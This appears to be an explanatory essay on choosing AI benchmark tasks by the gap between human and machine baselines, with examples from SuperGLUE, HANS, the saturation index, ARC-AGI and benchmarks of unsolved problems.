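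Bowman and Dahl claim that collecting examples on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Their main argument is that researchers could climb the leaderboard of such a benchmark by building a model that makes different mistakes without being better. Suppose two equally accurate models each miss 100 of 1,000 items, and 40 of those items are the same. If a team keeps only the first model's 100 misses, the first model scores zero and the second scores 60%, because the second model's other 60 mistakes are no longer in the test.

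This argument is weaker against filtering whole tasks. An accepted task still contains the items that the machine baseline got right, so a new model loses points for missing them. But its score would not drop if it got worse at a rejected task.

The other half of the claim, that model failures aren't necessary, depends on the benchmark's size. An easy benchmark can still separate two good systems if it has enough reliable items. Bowman and Dahl estimate that detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many items as detecting one from 80% to 81%. The standard error formula for separate samples gives a factor of about 12, because scores near 100% vary less by chance. Either factor requires a much larger dataset, and Bowman and Dahl estimate that 500,000 items with ten labels each would cost over $1 million.

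### A small gap can hide a missing ability

On MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one text supports or contradicts another, BERT was only 5.3 points behind people. SuperGLUE kept just the two hardest GLUE tasks, which didn't include MNLI. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models were doing well on MNLI by following crude rules, such as assuming that a text supports any sentence made from its words. MNLI's training data encourages this rule, which gives the right answer for 2,158 of the items it applies to and the wrong answer for 261.

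HANS tests this with 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The rules give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. The smaller standard version of BERT, trained on MNLI, scored 84% on MNLI and was then tested on HANS. Guessing would score 50% in each of the last two columns.

| Rule: the first sentence supports the second if... | Example where the rule fails | BERT when the rule is right | BERT when the rule is wrong |
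|---|---|---|---|
| it contains all the same words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| it contains the second as an unbroken string of words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| it contains the second as a complete grammatical unit | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

BERT behaved almost as if it were applying the rules. It was wrong every time McCoy and colleagues swapped the subject and object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators".

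They then added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, an increase of about 8%. BERT's accuracy rose to 100% in all six groups, but its MNLI score rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%. MNLI scores barely differed between a model that relied on the shortcuts and one that didn't, so keeping MNLI in SuperGLUE would not have exposed the problem. It would be a mistake to conclude from a small gap that machines can judge entailment, and to stop looking for a better test.

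The extra training also didn't fully repair the ability. When McCoy and colleagues left some sentence types out of the added pairs, BERT handled some of those types well and got others completely wrong. On another research group's sentences where the word-overlap rule fails, the extra training raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

HANS itself might have failed the headroom filter. BERT averaged 55% across the six groups and crowdworkers averaged 76%, a gap of 21 points, but the crowdworkers' average is below the 80% minimum in the decision rule given earlier. Three linguists averaged 97%. A majority vote of five crowdworkers would reach about 91% if their mistakes were independent, but some of the sentences are known to mislead many readers in the same way. Whether a team accepts a test as revealing as HANS could therefore depend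 on which people it tests and how it combines their answers.

Newer benchmarks can also have a narrow range of items, which a good score doesn't show. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it would handle larger numbers.

### People can disagree for good reasons

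A low human score sometimes means a question has more than one reasonable answer. Bowman and Dahl cite research that found significant ambiguity in 20% of items across several entailment datasets.

Suppose readers split 60–40 on whether each message in a task is empathetic, and the answer key records the majority view. A typical reader who answers honestly would match the key 60% of the time, and a majority vote of five readers would match it about 68% of the time. A model that has learned which view most readers take could score 100%. Headroom against the vote would be −32 points, and the team would drop the task. But the score would show only that the model can predict the majority view. The model might still be unable to identify which messages divide readers, or explain why.

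Another problem with SuperGLUE's empathy task was that its answer key came from writers' ratings of their own feelings. Using readers' judgments instead would fix that, but readers would still disagree. Bowman and Dahl suggest either discarding ambiguous items or asking the model to predict the distribution of people's answers. Discarding items makes sense when careless writing causes the ambiguity. But disagreement is part of the subject in tasks about empathy, humour or offence, so a benchmark that left it out would measure something simpler.

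If the model has to predict a distribution, the human baseline should come from people doing the same thing. One group could give its own opinions while a second estimates how the first divided. This takes many more ratings. Even with 20 readers per message, a 60–40 split has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Bean and colleagues add that a team should describe its raters and check whether groups of them answer differently.

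### A large gap can come from the wrong difficulty

A team can also accept a task for the wrong reason when something other than the intended ability lowers the machine's score. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed use structured answer formats such as JSON, which can themselves be hard for models. A model might solve a problem but lose the point because of a missing bracket. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the format separately and allowing retries.

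A baseline gap can depend heavily on how the model answers. Most of the gaps in BIG-Bench Hard closed once researchers let a model reason in writing. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) notes that earlier models had fallen short when "asked directly". The tasks were still useful for showing what written reasoning adds, but the original gaps were weaker evidence of the models' abilities than they seemed.

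Long inputs can also widen the gap. BERT can process only about 512 tokens at once, so a task with longer passages would have shown a large gap in 2019 even if the questions were trivial. But length can be a legitimate part of a task. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) criticises the short inputs in BIG-Bench Hard, about 700 characters on average, because real reasoning problems often involve much more text. A team can give the model only the relevant passages and see how much the score rises. The team then has to decide whether finding those passages is part of the skill it wants to test.

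Bad labels and unclear questions lower the machine score too, and such defects are common among the hardest items. *MMGist* (2026) tested 12 models on 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks that combine images and text. There were 695 items that no model solved, and a manual check found that 27.8% of them (about 193) were defective.

Once a team has results from many models, it can look for such items by calculating each item's discrimination, which is the correlation between getting that item right and the score on all the other items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) gives examples from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. One item had a discrimination of 0.84, so models that did well overall usually got it right. Two others had discriminations near zero or negative, and some strong models missed them while weaker ones got them right. All three could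 have the same gap between people and a single machine baseline. Low discrimination doesn't prove that an item is bad, since the item may test a separate skill, but the team can use it to decide which items to read first.

Reading the machine's wrong answers is a simpler check that needs only one model. If most mistakes in a test of causal reasoning come from misread instructions, the gap doesn't measure a difference in causal reasoning. Bean and colleagues recommend such error analysis for every new benchmark. They found that only 53.4% of the papers they reviewed gave any evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to.

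### What the whole benchmark loses

Even if each task is judged correctly, the selected tasks together can give a distorted picture. BERT averaged 80.5 on GLUE, 6.6 points behind people, and 69.0 on SuperGLUE, 20.8 points behind. The gap was wider on SuperGLUE because its builders had chosen the tasks partly for BERT's poor performance on them, not because BERT had got worse at English.

The filtered average also doesn't reflect changes in the abilities that the removed tasks tested. Suppose a model scores 95% on seven tasks and 60% on three, for an average of 84.5%. A team that keeps only the three hard tasks reports 60%. An update then raises the score on each hard task to 65% but lowers the score on one easy task from 95% to 70%. The filtered average rises by 5 points, while the full average falls by one point and the individual scores show a serious 25-point drop on one task.

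Vendrow and colleagues argue that discarding solved benchmarks also removes the incentive to fix models' last few errors. They took samples from 15 older benchmarks, removed or corrected the bad items they found, and tested leading models as of January 2025. On most of the 15, no model got everything right. Many models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, failed a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen until "it" gets full of ink, answering that "it" was the pen. Developers had sometimes stopped reporting scores on such benchmarks because they assumed the remaining errors were in the answer key.

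For most of the 15 benchmarks that Vendrow and colleagues checked, bad items accounted for more than half of the apparent model failures. They rejected 352 of the 600 items they sampled from VQA v2.0, which asks questions about photographs. A team that wants to keep an easy task therefore has to remove its bad items first, or it can't tell a model's occasional errors from errors in the answer key.

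If untrained people must be able to do every task, the benchmark also excludes anything that requires knowledge of medicine, law or science. Wang and colleagues stated this exclusion openly, and it was sensible for a test of everyday English. But Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, expected further progress in language technology to cause upheaval in areas including medicine and law. A benchmark limited to what most people can do would give little warning of this. The remedy is to measure the human baseline with paid, qualified participants, as GPQA did.

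A benchmark can be both difficult and broad. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* attributes the success of BIG-Bench Hard perhaps mostly to its wide range of skills, from arithmetic to understanding humour. The original BIG-Bench had 204 tasks, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), so a strict filter could still leave 23 varied ones. SuperGLUE had only about 30 proposals to choose from. A team with a small pool should list the skills it wants to cover before it sees any scores, and look for a harder task whenever the filter leaves one of those skills untested.

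### Which purposes the filter suits

The filter works best for ranking new methods, which is what SuperGLUE used it for. If every system scores 98%, a better one has almost no room to score higher. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items lose their value first as models improve, and that the share of informative items in a benchmark keeps shrinking. *MMGist* found that models averaged above 90% on nearly half of its 23,250 items. Running those items costs money and adds little to a ranking.

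The filter is also cheap. At SuperGLUE's rate of pay, five answers to each of 100 items cost about $100 if each answer takes 30 seconds. The two scores and the rule are easy to publish, so other researchers can repeat the measurements and dispute the decision. A panel's opinion that one task is more interesting than another would be much harder to check. Declerck and colleagues could criticise SuperGLUE's human baselines in such detail partly because its builders had published so much about them.

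Ranking needs items that some systems get right as well as items that some get wrong. Ndzomga (2026) tested this in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, using results from eight agent benchmarks. The study compared ways of choosing a smaller set of items by how well each preserved the ranking of agents, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

| Items kept | Average rank correlation with the full benchmark |
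|---|---|
| Those that 30% to 70% of past attempts solved | 0.91 |
| The easiest | 0.89 |
| A random selection | 0.82 |
| The hardest | 0.64 |

The easiest items did well partly because these benchmarks contain many very hard items, so the "easiest" ones were often of medium difficulty. The hardest items did badly because nearly every agent failed them. In the statistical model Ndzomga uses, the information an item gives about an agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the agent solves it. The information is highest when p is 50% and falls to about a third of that when p is 10% or 90%.

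The headroom filter has no lower limit on the machine score, so it can admit a task on which every current system scores zero. Such a task may be worth keeping for the future, but it can't yet rank systems. A team that wants a working leaderboard should check that at least two systems of different strength get clearly different scores on the task.

Keeping only the middle items reduced the number of items by 44% to 70%, but Ndzomga advises against using the smaller sets for claims about absolute ability. In his tests, the best selection methods kept rank correlations at 0.90 or above but predicted an agent's score on the full benchmark much less reliably.

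Filtering tasks by baseline gap removes the ones needed for regression testing, which checks that an update hasn't broken anything. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* recommends separating regression tests, which a system should nearly always pass, from capability tests, which leave plenty of room for improvement. Anthropic's *continuous evals in ci* describes adding a permanent test for every failure in real use.

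A drop of a given size is also easier to detect on easy tasks. On 500 items, a drop from 99% to 96% is about three times the standard error of the difference between two separate samples, while a drop from 60% to 57% is about equal to it, so a team could easily mistake the smaller signal for noise. Tasks that are no longer useful on a leaderboard can therefore go into the regression tests once someone has checked their answer keys.

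Items that the strongest models all solve may still give some information about how able models are. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compares pairs of correct solutions to such items and finds that the comparison helps to predict ability. The comparison helps less when more models have to solve an item before it counts as saturated, perhaps because this removes the items on which strong and weak models' correct solutions differ most.

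Safety thresholds need yet another rule for choosing tasks. If a developer is testing whether a model can help with something dangerous, the tasks the model already does well are the most important to keep, but the headroom filter would drop them. The developer should choose tasks for their connection to the harm and use the human baseline to judge how serious a given score is. Tasks that test whether a model is reliable enough for a hospital should resemble the hospital's work, and the pass mark should reflect how much harm a mistake could do. Even a model with a perfect score on 200 items could plausibly have a true error rate of up to about 1.5%.

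A filtered benchmark is a poor guide to what models can do in general, and relying on old results makes the picture less accurate. Bowman found papers citing a 2017 demonstration of models' weaknesses in reading comprehension as if it applied to current systems. The best model in that study had scored 39% on the harder of its two test sets, and a 2019 model scored 69%. The HANS results need the same caution because they describe models trained on MNLI in 2019. Bowman argues that understating what systems can do damages researchers' credibility and leaves society less prepared for the effects of more capable systems. A team that wants to describe ability should define the range of tasks first, sample from it without looking at model scores, and report the easy tasks alongside the hard ones.

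## When models reach the human score

SuperGLUE's later results give little support to the idea that a task should stay useful for longer if it starts with more headroom, and results from two newer benchmarks give even less.

### SuperGLUE after its launch

SuperGLUE came out in May 2019 with an average human score of 89.8. Systems first passed that score in January 2021, when Microsoft's DeBERTa averaged 90.3. Declerck and colleagues report that by 2023 the human baseline had fallen to eighth place on the SuperGLUE leaderboard and 23rd on GLUE's.

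The next table compares each task's headroom at launch and in 2023. The 2023 score is the best among the five leading systems. For CommitmentBank, MultiRC and ReCoRD, the table uses only F1.

| Task | Headroom at launch | People | Best later score | Headroom later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSC | 35.7 | 100.0 | 98.6 | 1.4 |
| COPA | 26.2 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 0.6 |
| ReCoRD | 19.7 | 91.7 | 96.4 | −4.7 |
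| RTE | 14.6 | 93.6 | 96.0 | −2.4 |
| MultiRC | 11.8 | 81.8 | 89.6 | −7.8 |
| CommitmentBank | 11.1 | 95.8 | 98.6 | −2.8 |
| WiC | 10.5 | 80.0 | 77.7 | 2.3 |
| BoolQ | 10.0 | 89.0 | 92.4 | −3.4 |

WSC had the largest gap at launch, and models closed nearly all of it. People still outscored models on WiC in 2023, even though its launch gap was one of the smallest. The rank correlation between the two headroom columns is only about 0.19, which could easily be chance with eight tasks.

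Even the weak correlation is partly an artefact, because humans scored 100% on COPA and WSC and no system could exceed that. The best systems missed two of WSC's 146 items and about three of COPA's 500, which left almost no room for improvement on either task.

WiC probably lasted for a different reason. The five systems scored between 77.1 and 77.7 on it, a difference of about eight items, while their RTE scores ranged from 92.6 to 96.0. Such similar WiC scores may mean that the answer key is limiting them, and that key depends on how dictionaries divide a word's meanings. The human lead is also only about one standard error, because the human score covers just 300 items. The fact that WiC lasted is therefore weak evidence that it measured a skill machines lacked.

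How long a task remains useful also depends on the kind of system being tested. The leading systems had trained on each task's examples. ChatGPT, prompted without any examples, scored 86.8 on BoolQ, 64.6 on WiC and 58.0 on COPA in tests that Declerck and colleagues cite. On COPA, the best fine-tuned system was therefore less than one point below the human score, while ChatGPT was 42 points below it.

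### The saturation index

When the top models score close together on a benchmark, Akhtar and colleagues call it saturation if the scores are near the ceiling and stagnation if further improvement looks possible. A new kind of model might still score clearly higher than the rest on a stagnated benchmark.

Their saturation index, S, compares the gap between the best score (s₁) and the fifth-best (s₅) with the standard error of that gap:

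SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

The usual formula divides by n, the number of items, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise and falls toward 0 as the gap grows.

MATH-500, for example, has 500 competition mathematics problems. The best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%:

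SE = √( [0.992 × 0.008 + 0.982 × 0.018] / 22.4 ) = 0.0338

R = 0.010 / 0.0338 = 0.296

S = exp(−0.296²) = 0.92

Akhtar and colleagues classify a benchmark's saturation as high if it scores at least 0.7 and very high if it scores at least 0.9. Of the 60 benchmarks they scored, 29 reached 0.7, including 14 that reached 0.9.

The number of benchmarks counted as saturated depends heavily on the choice of √n. With the usual formula, MATH-500's index would drop from 0.92 to 0.14, which is in the low category. Only 18.3% of the 60 benchmarks stayed in the same category after this change, although the overall ranking remained similar (a rank correlation of 0.92). The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for counting saturated ones.

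Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. Saturation was high in 42.9% of benchmarks released in the previous two years and 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the age trend was not statistically significant on its own. In an analysis of many properties together, age and the number of items were most consistently associated with saturation.

Benchmarks with more items were less saturated, but this result partly follows from the formula. If MATH-500 had 5,000 items and the models' scores stayed the same, its saturation index would fall from 0.92 to 0.76. More items help separate models, so the association is real, but it doesn't show that models improve more slowly on large benchmarks.

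Keeping the test set private made no measurable difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks had private test sets. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

Akhtar and colleagues don't use the human score as the ceiling because it is often missing or inconsistently measured, and because models can still differ after passing it. On BoolQ, for example, all five leading systems beat people, but the best scored 1.9 points above the worst. By the usual formula, that gap is 2.7 standard errors, so BoolQ scores could still distinguish some of these systems.

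Scores can also level off far below 100%. Majumdar applied the index to different types of task and found that the saturated mathematics benchmarks all had near-perfect top scores. Question-answering benchmarks with more ambiguous questions, such as QuAC, had levelled off much lower. WiC resembles these question-answering benchmarks.

### Finding harder tasks

Once models reach the human score, builders can apply the headroom filter again to new candidate tasks, as SuperGLUE did after GLUE. The machine baseline has to be a current system, so more candidates will fail than last time. If too few everyday tasks pass, the builders can turn to tasks that need experts.

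*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces this change in mathematics benchmarks, from primary-school arithmetic to research problems. Models took about three years to pass 90% on GSM8K, the arithmetic benchmark. Grok-3 scored 93.3% on AIME 2025, a competition for strong school students, as soon as the problems came out. FrontierMath's problems can take experts days, but about a year after the benchmark's release, GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 40.7% of those in the first three tiers.

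Expert baselines are expensive. If each of 100 problems takes an expert eight hours at $100 an hour, collecting five answers to each would cost $400,000, compared with about $100 for the human baseline on a SuperGLUE task.

A team of experts can set a higher bar than one expert, depending on how the builders combine their answers. If five experts each solve 40% of the problems independently, about 92% of the problems will be solved by at least one of them, but a majority vote will be right on only about 32%. The 92% figure is fair if the team can recognise a correct solution when one member finds it, as mathematicians often can with a proof.

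### Easy for people and hard for machines

The ARC Prize Foundation tries not to test expert knowledge at all. Its ARC-AGI benchmarks use unfamiliar puzzles that ordinary people can solve but machines can't, at least at launch. In ARC-AGI-2, a test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that have no instructions, so players must also discover the goal.

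Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, and *ARC-AGI-3* describe similar rules for human testing. The latest model scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 407 | 486 |
| People who tried each task | 2 to 10 | About 10 |
| Minimum for keeping a task | Two people solve it | Two people complete every level on their first play |
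| Share of human attempts that succeeded | 75% | 42% on the 25 public games |
| Best model around launch | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Best model, November 2026 | 95.8% | 100% |

Participants came from the general public and received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. For ARC-AGI-3, the builders tested 414 candidate games and released 135. As a machine baseline, they also ran a program that pressed buttons at random. It was not supposed to complete a level more than once in 10,000 tries, although they accepted easier introductory levels.

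The foundation describes both benchmarks as 100% solvable by people. This means that at least some people solved each task, but not necessarily most. If ten people played a game that only one person in ten could solve, the game would still have about a 26% chance of passing the two-person rule.

The 42% for ARC-AGI-3 combines the public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, where players completed 145 of 342 attempts. Success ranged from 2 of 14 attempts on one game to 10 of 10 on another. The private games, on which the foundation tests models, are harder. If the average attempt were the human baseline, both benchmarks would fall below the 80% minimum in the decision rule given earlier. The foundation's rule shows that the tasks are possible without training, but many of them are too hard to be called "easy for humans."

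ARC-AGI-3 scores models on efficiency as well as success. If the median person who completed a level needed h actions and the model needed a, the model's score for that level is roughly

Score = (h / a)²

with a cap slightly above 100%. A model that takes 100 actions where people take 10 gets 1%. The foundation stops a model after five times the human number of actions, when it could earn at most 4% for the level. The launch scores below 1% therefore don't distinguish a model that would have finished slowly from one that would never have finished.

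Models caught up quickly. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.2 reached 52.9% at $1.90 per task, according to the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 89.2%, well above the average human success rate. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 7.8% in early July, 30.2% in late July and 99.95% on 2 September. In November, GPT-6.2 scored 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%.

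Much of the original gap came from limits on what models could remember between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of letting GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares a similar set-up with the foundation's standard one, in which a model keeps only the notes it writes. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with the developer's memory features and 62.7% without them. GPT-6.2 also used such features to get its perfect score, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

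GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. The ARC Prize Foundation had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after learning to finish the games. It observes that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

This helps explain why a large gap can close so fast. If a model fails everywhere because it lacks one thing, supplying that thing can raise its score on almost every item at once. Better memory had this effect on ARC-AGI-3, and extra training examples had it on the Winograd schemas. The size of the gap therefore doesn't measure how many separate problems a model has to overcome.

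SuperGLUE's average gap of 18 points between the machine and human baselines lasted 20 months, while ARC-AGI-3's gap of almost 100 points lasted less than six. The comparison is imperfect because models were improving faster in 2026 than in 2019, but it is a good reason not to treat low first scores as a guarantee that a benchmark will last.

The saturation index can't provide such a forecast either. With 55 games in the test set, the index is 0.98 for the four model scores published at ARC-AGI-3's launch and 0.82 for the five best scores in November. It was high at launch because every model failed and in November because the best models all succeeded, so it has to be read alongside the scores. ARC-AGI-3 still separates models well outside the top group. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4% and Grok 4.7 scored 10.1%.

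Training on similar puzzles may also have shortened the time these benchmarks stayed useful. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that developers can have a model invent puzzles like those in the earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks, check its own solutions and train on millions of the results. As evidence, it reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's number code for colours although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. This shows that the model had seen ARC-style data, but not how much that raised its score. The foundation deliberately made ARC-AGI-3's private games different from the public ones, which makes this kind of preparation harder but can't rule it out.

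A large difference in cost remains between people and machines. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while people cost about $13 per attempt before bonuses. A benchmark that limited spending could still show a gap, although falling prices might close that gap too.

### When people can't check the answers

Everything so far assumes that some person can solve the task or at least recognise the right answer. Marro and colleagues argue that this assumption is starting to fail. They describe a "post-comprehension regime", in which at least one of the following is true:

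- People can't reliably write questions that are hard enough for the best models.
- People can't verify a proposed reference answer.
- People can't judge a model's whole answer.
- People can't tell whether a question is difficult or just ambiguous.

A specific mistake is often easier to check than a complete solution. A mathematician might need weeks to verify a 50-page proof but only minutes to confirm that one step fails. The proposed method therefore counts an answer as correct if other models can't find an error in it that stands up to checking.

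One model writes a question and its own answer, and all the other models look for faults in both. If any of their objections holds up, the question is dropped from the test. Otherwise, the other models answer it, and the model that wrote it tries to find errors in their answers. A panel of models judges each alleged error, and people decide when the panel isn't unanimous.

The method then estimates a strength β for each model and a difficulty θ for each question from the results:

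Chance that the answer survives = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β − θ)))

A model whose strength equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance, and one that is a point stronger has a 73% chance.

Marro and colleagues tried this with eight models and 352 mathematics questions, using about 90 hours of human work. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with rankings from three mathematics competitions. This is limited evidence for the method, because the models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 and almost any sensible test would put them in roughly the right order. The four strongest models clustered at the top, and models this close together are harder to rank.

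Replacing the human judges with any one of the models, even GPT-3.5, left the ranking almost unchanged. This suggests that a judge can be much weaker than the systems it judges. But people could still check the disputed claims, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if they couldn't.

Surviving criticism also doesn't prove that an answer is right. About 4% of pairs of surviving answers to the same question contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The rate was at most 0.4% for pairs of leading models, but models can also agree because they make the same mistake. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger critic might later overturn an accepted answer, and that the method suits only subjects in which mistakes can be pinpointed. The method also gives no human baseline, so it can rank models but can't measure headroom.

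### Benchmarks made of unsolved problems

A benchmark can also consist of problems that nobody has solved, provided that a program can check any proposed solution. The builders then need neither an answer key nor a human baseline. For example, an item could ask for a way to colour every line between 43 points red or blue so that no five points have all their connecting lines in one colour. A program can test a colouring in seconds by checking all 962,598 groups of five points.

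Success on such an item is unusually strong evidence because the model can't have memorised a solution that didn't exist, and a wrong answer key can't make it look right. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. The same article discusses the model's low scores on ARC-AGI-3's puzzles. The human baseline was zero for the conjecture and, by the foundation's count, 100% for the puzzles, so difficulty for people was a poor guide to which tasks would be hard for this model.

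Failure, however, is almost impossible to interpret. Mathematicians have suspected since the 1990s that no such colouring of 43 points exists. If every model fails to find one, the problem may be too hard for them or may have no solution, and the score is the same either way. A model that scores 5 out of 50 may have solved a tenth of the solvable problems or all of them.

The checker is also harder to trust when a task has no known solution. In Terminal-Bench 3, the authors' own solutions exposed faulty items. Without such a solution, a checker that rejects correct answers could go unnoticed for years. Each success also uses up an item, because later models may have read the published solution, so models released at different times never take quite the same test.

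Builders can recover some of this information by adding related problems that people have solved. Geoffrey Exoo found a suitable colouring for 42 points in 1989. If the checker rejects his colouring, the builders know that the checker is broken. If a model can't find a colouring for 42 points, they learn nothing new from its failure on 43. For problems like this one, the best human result can also serve as the human baseline, so a model that exceeds it has done better than anyone who has tried.
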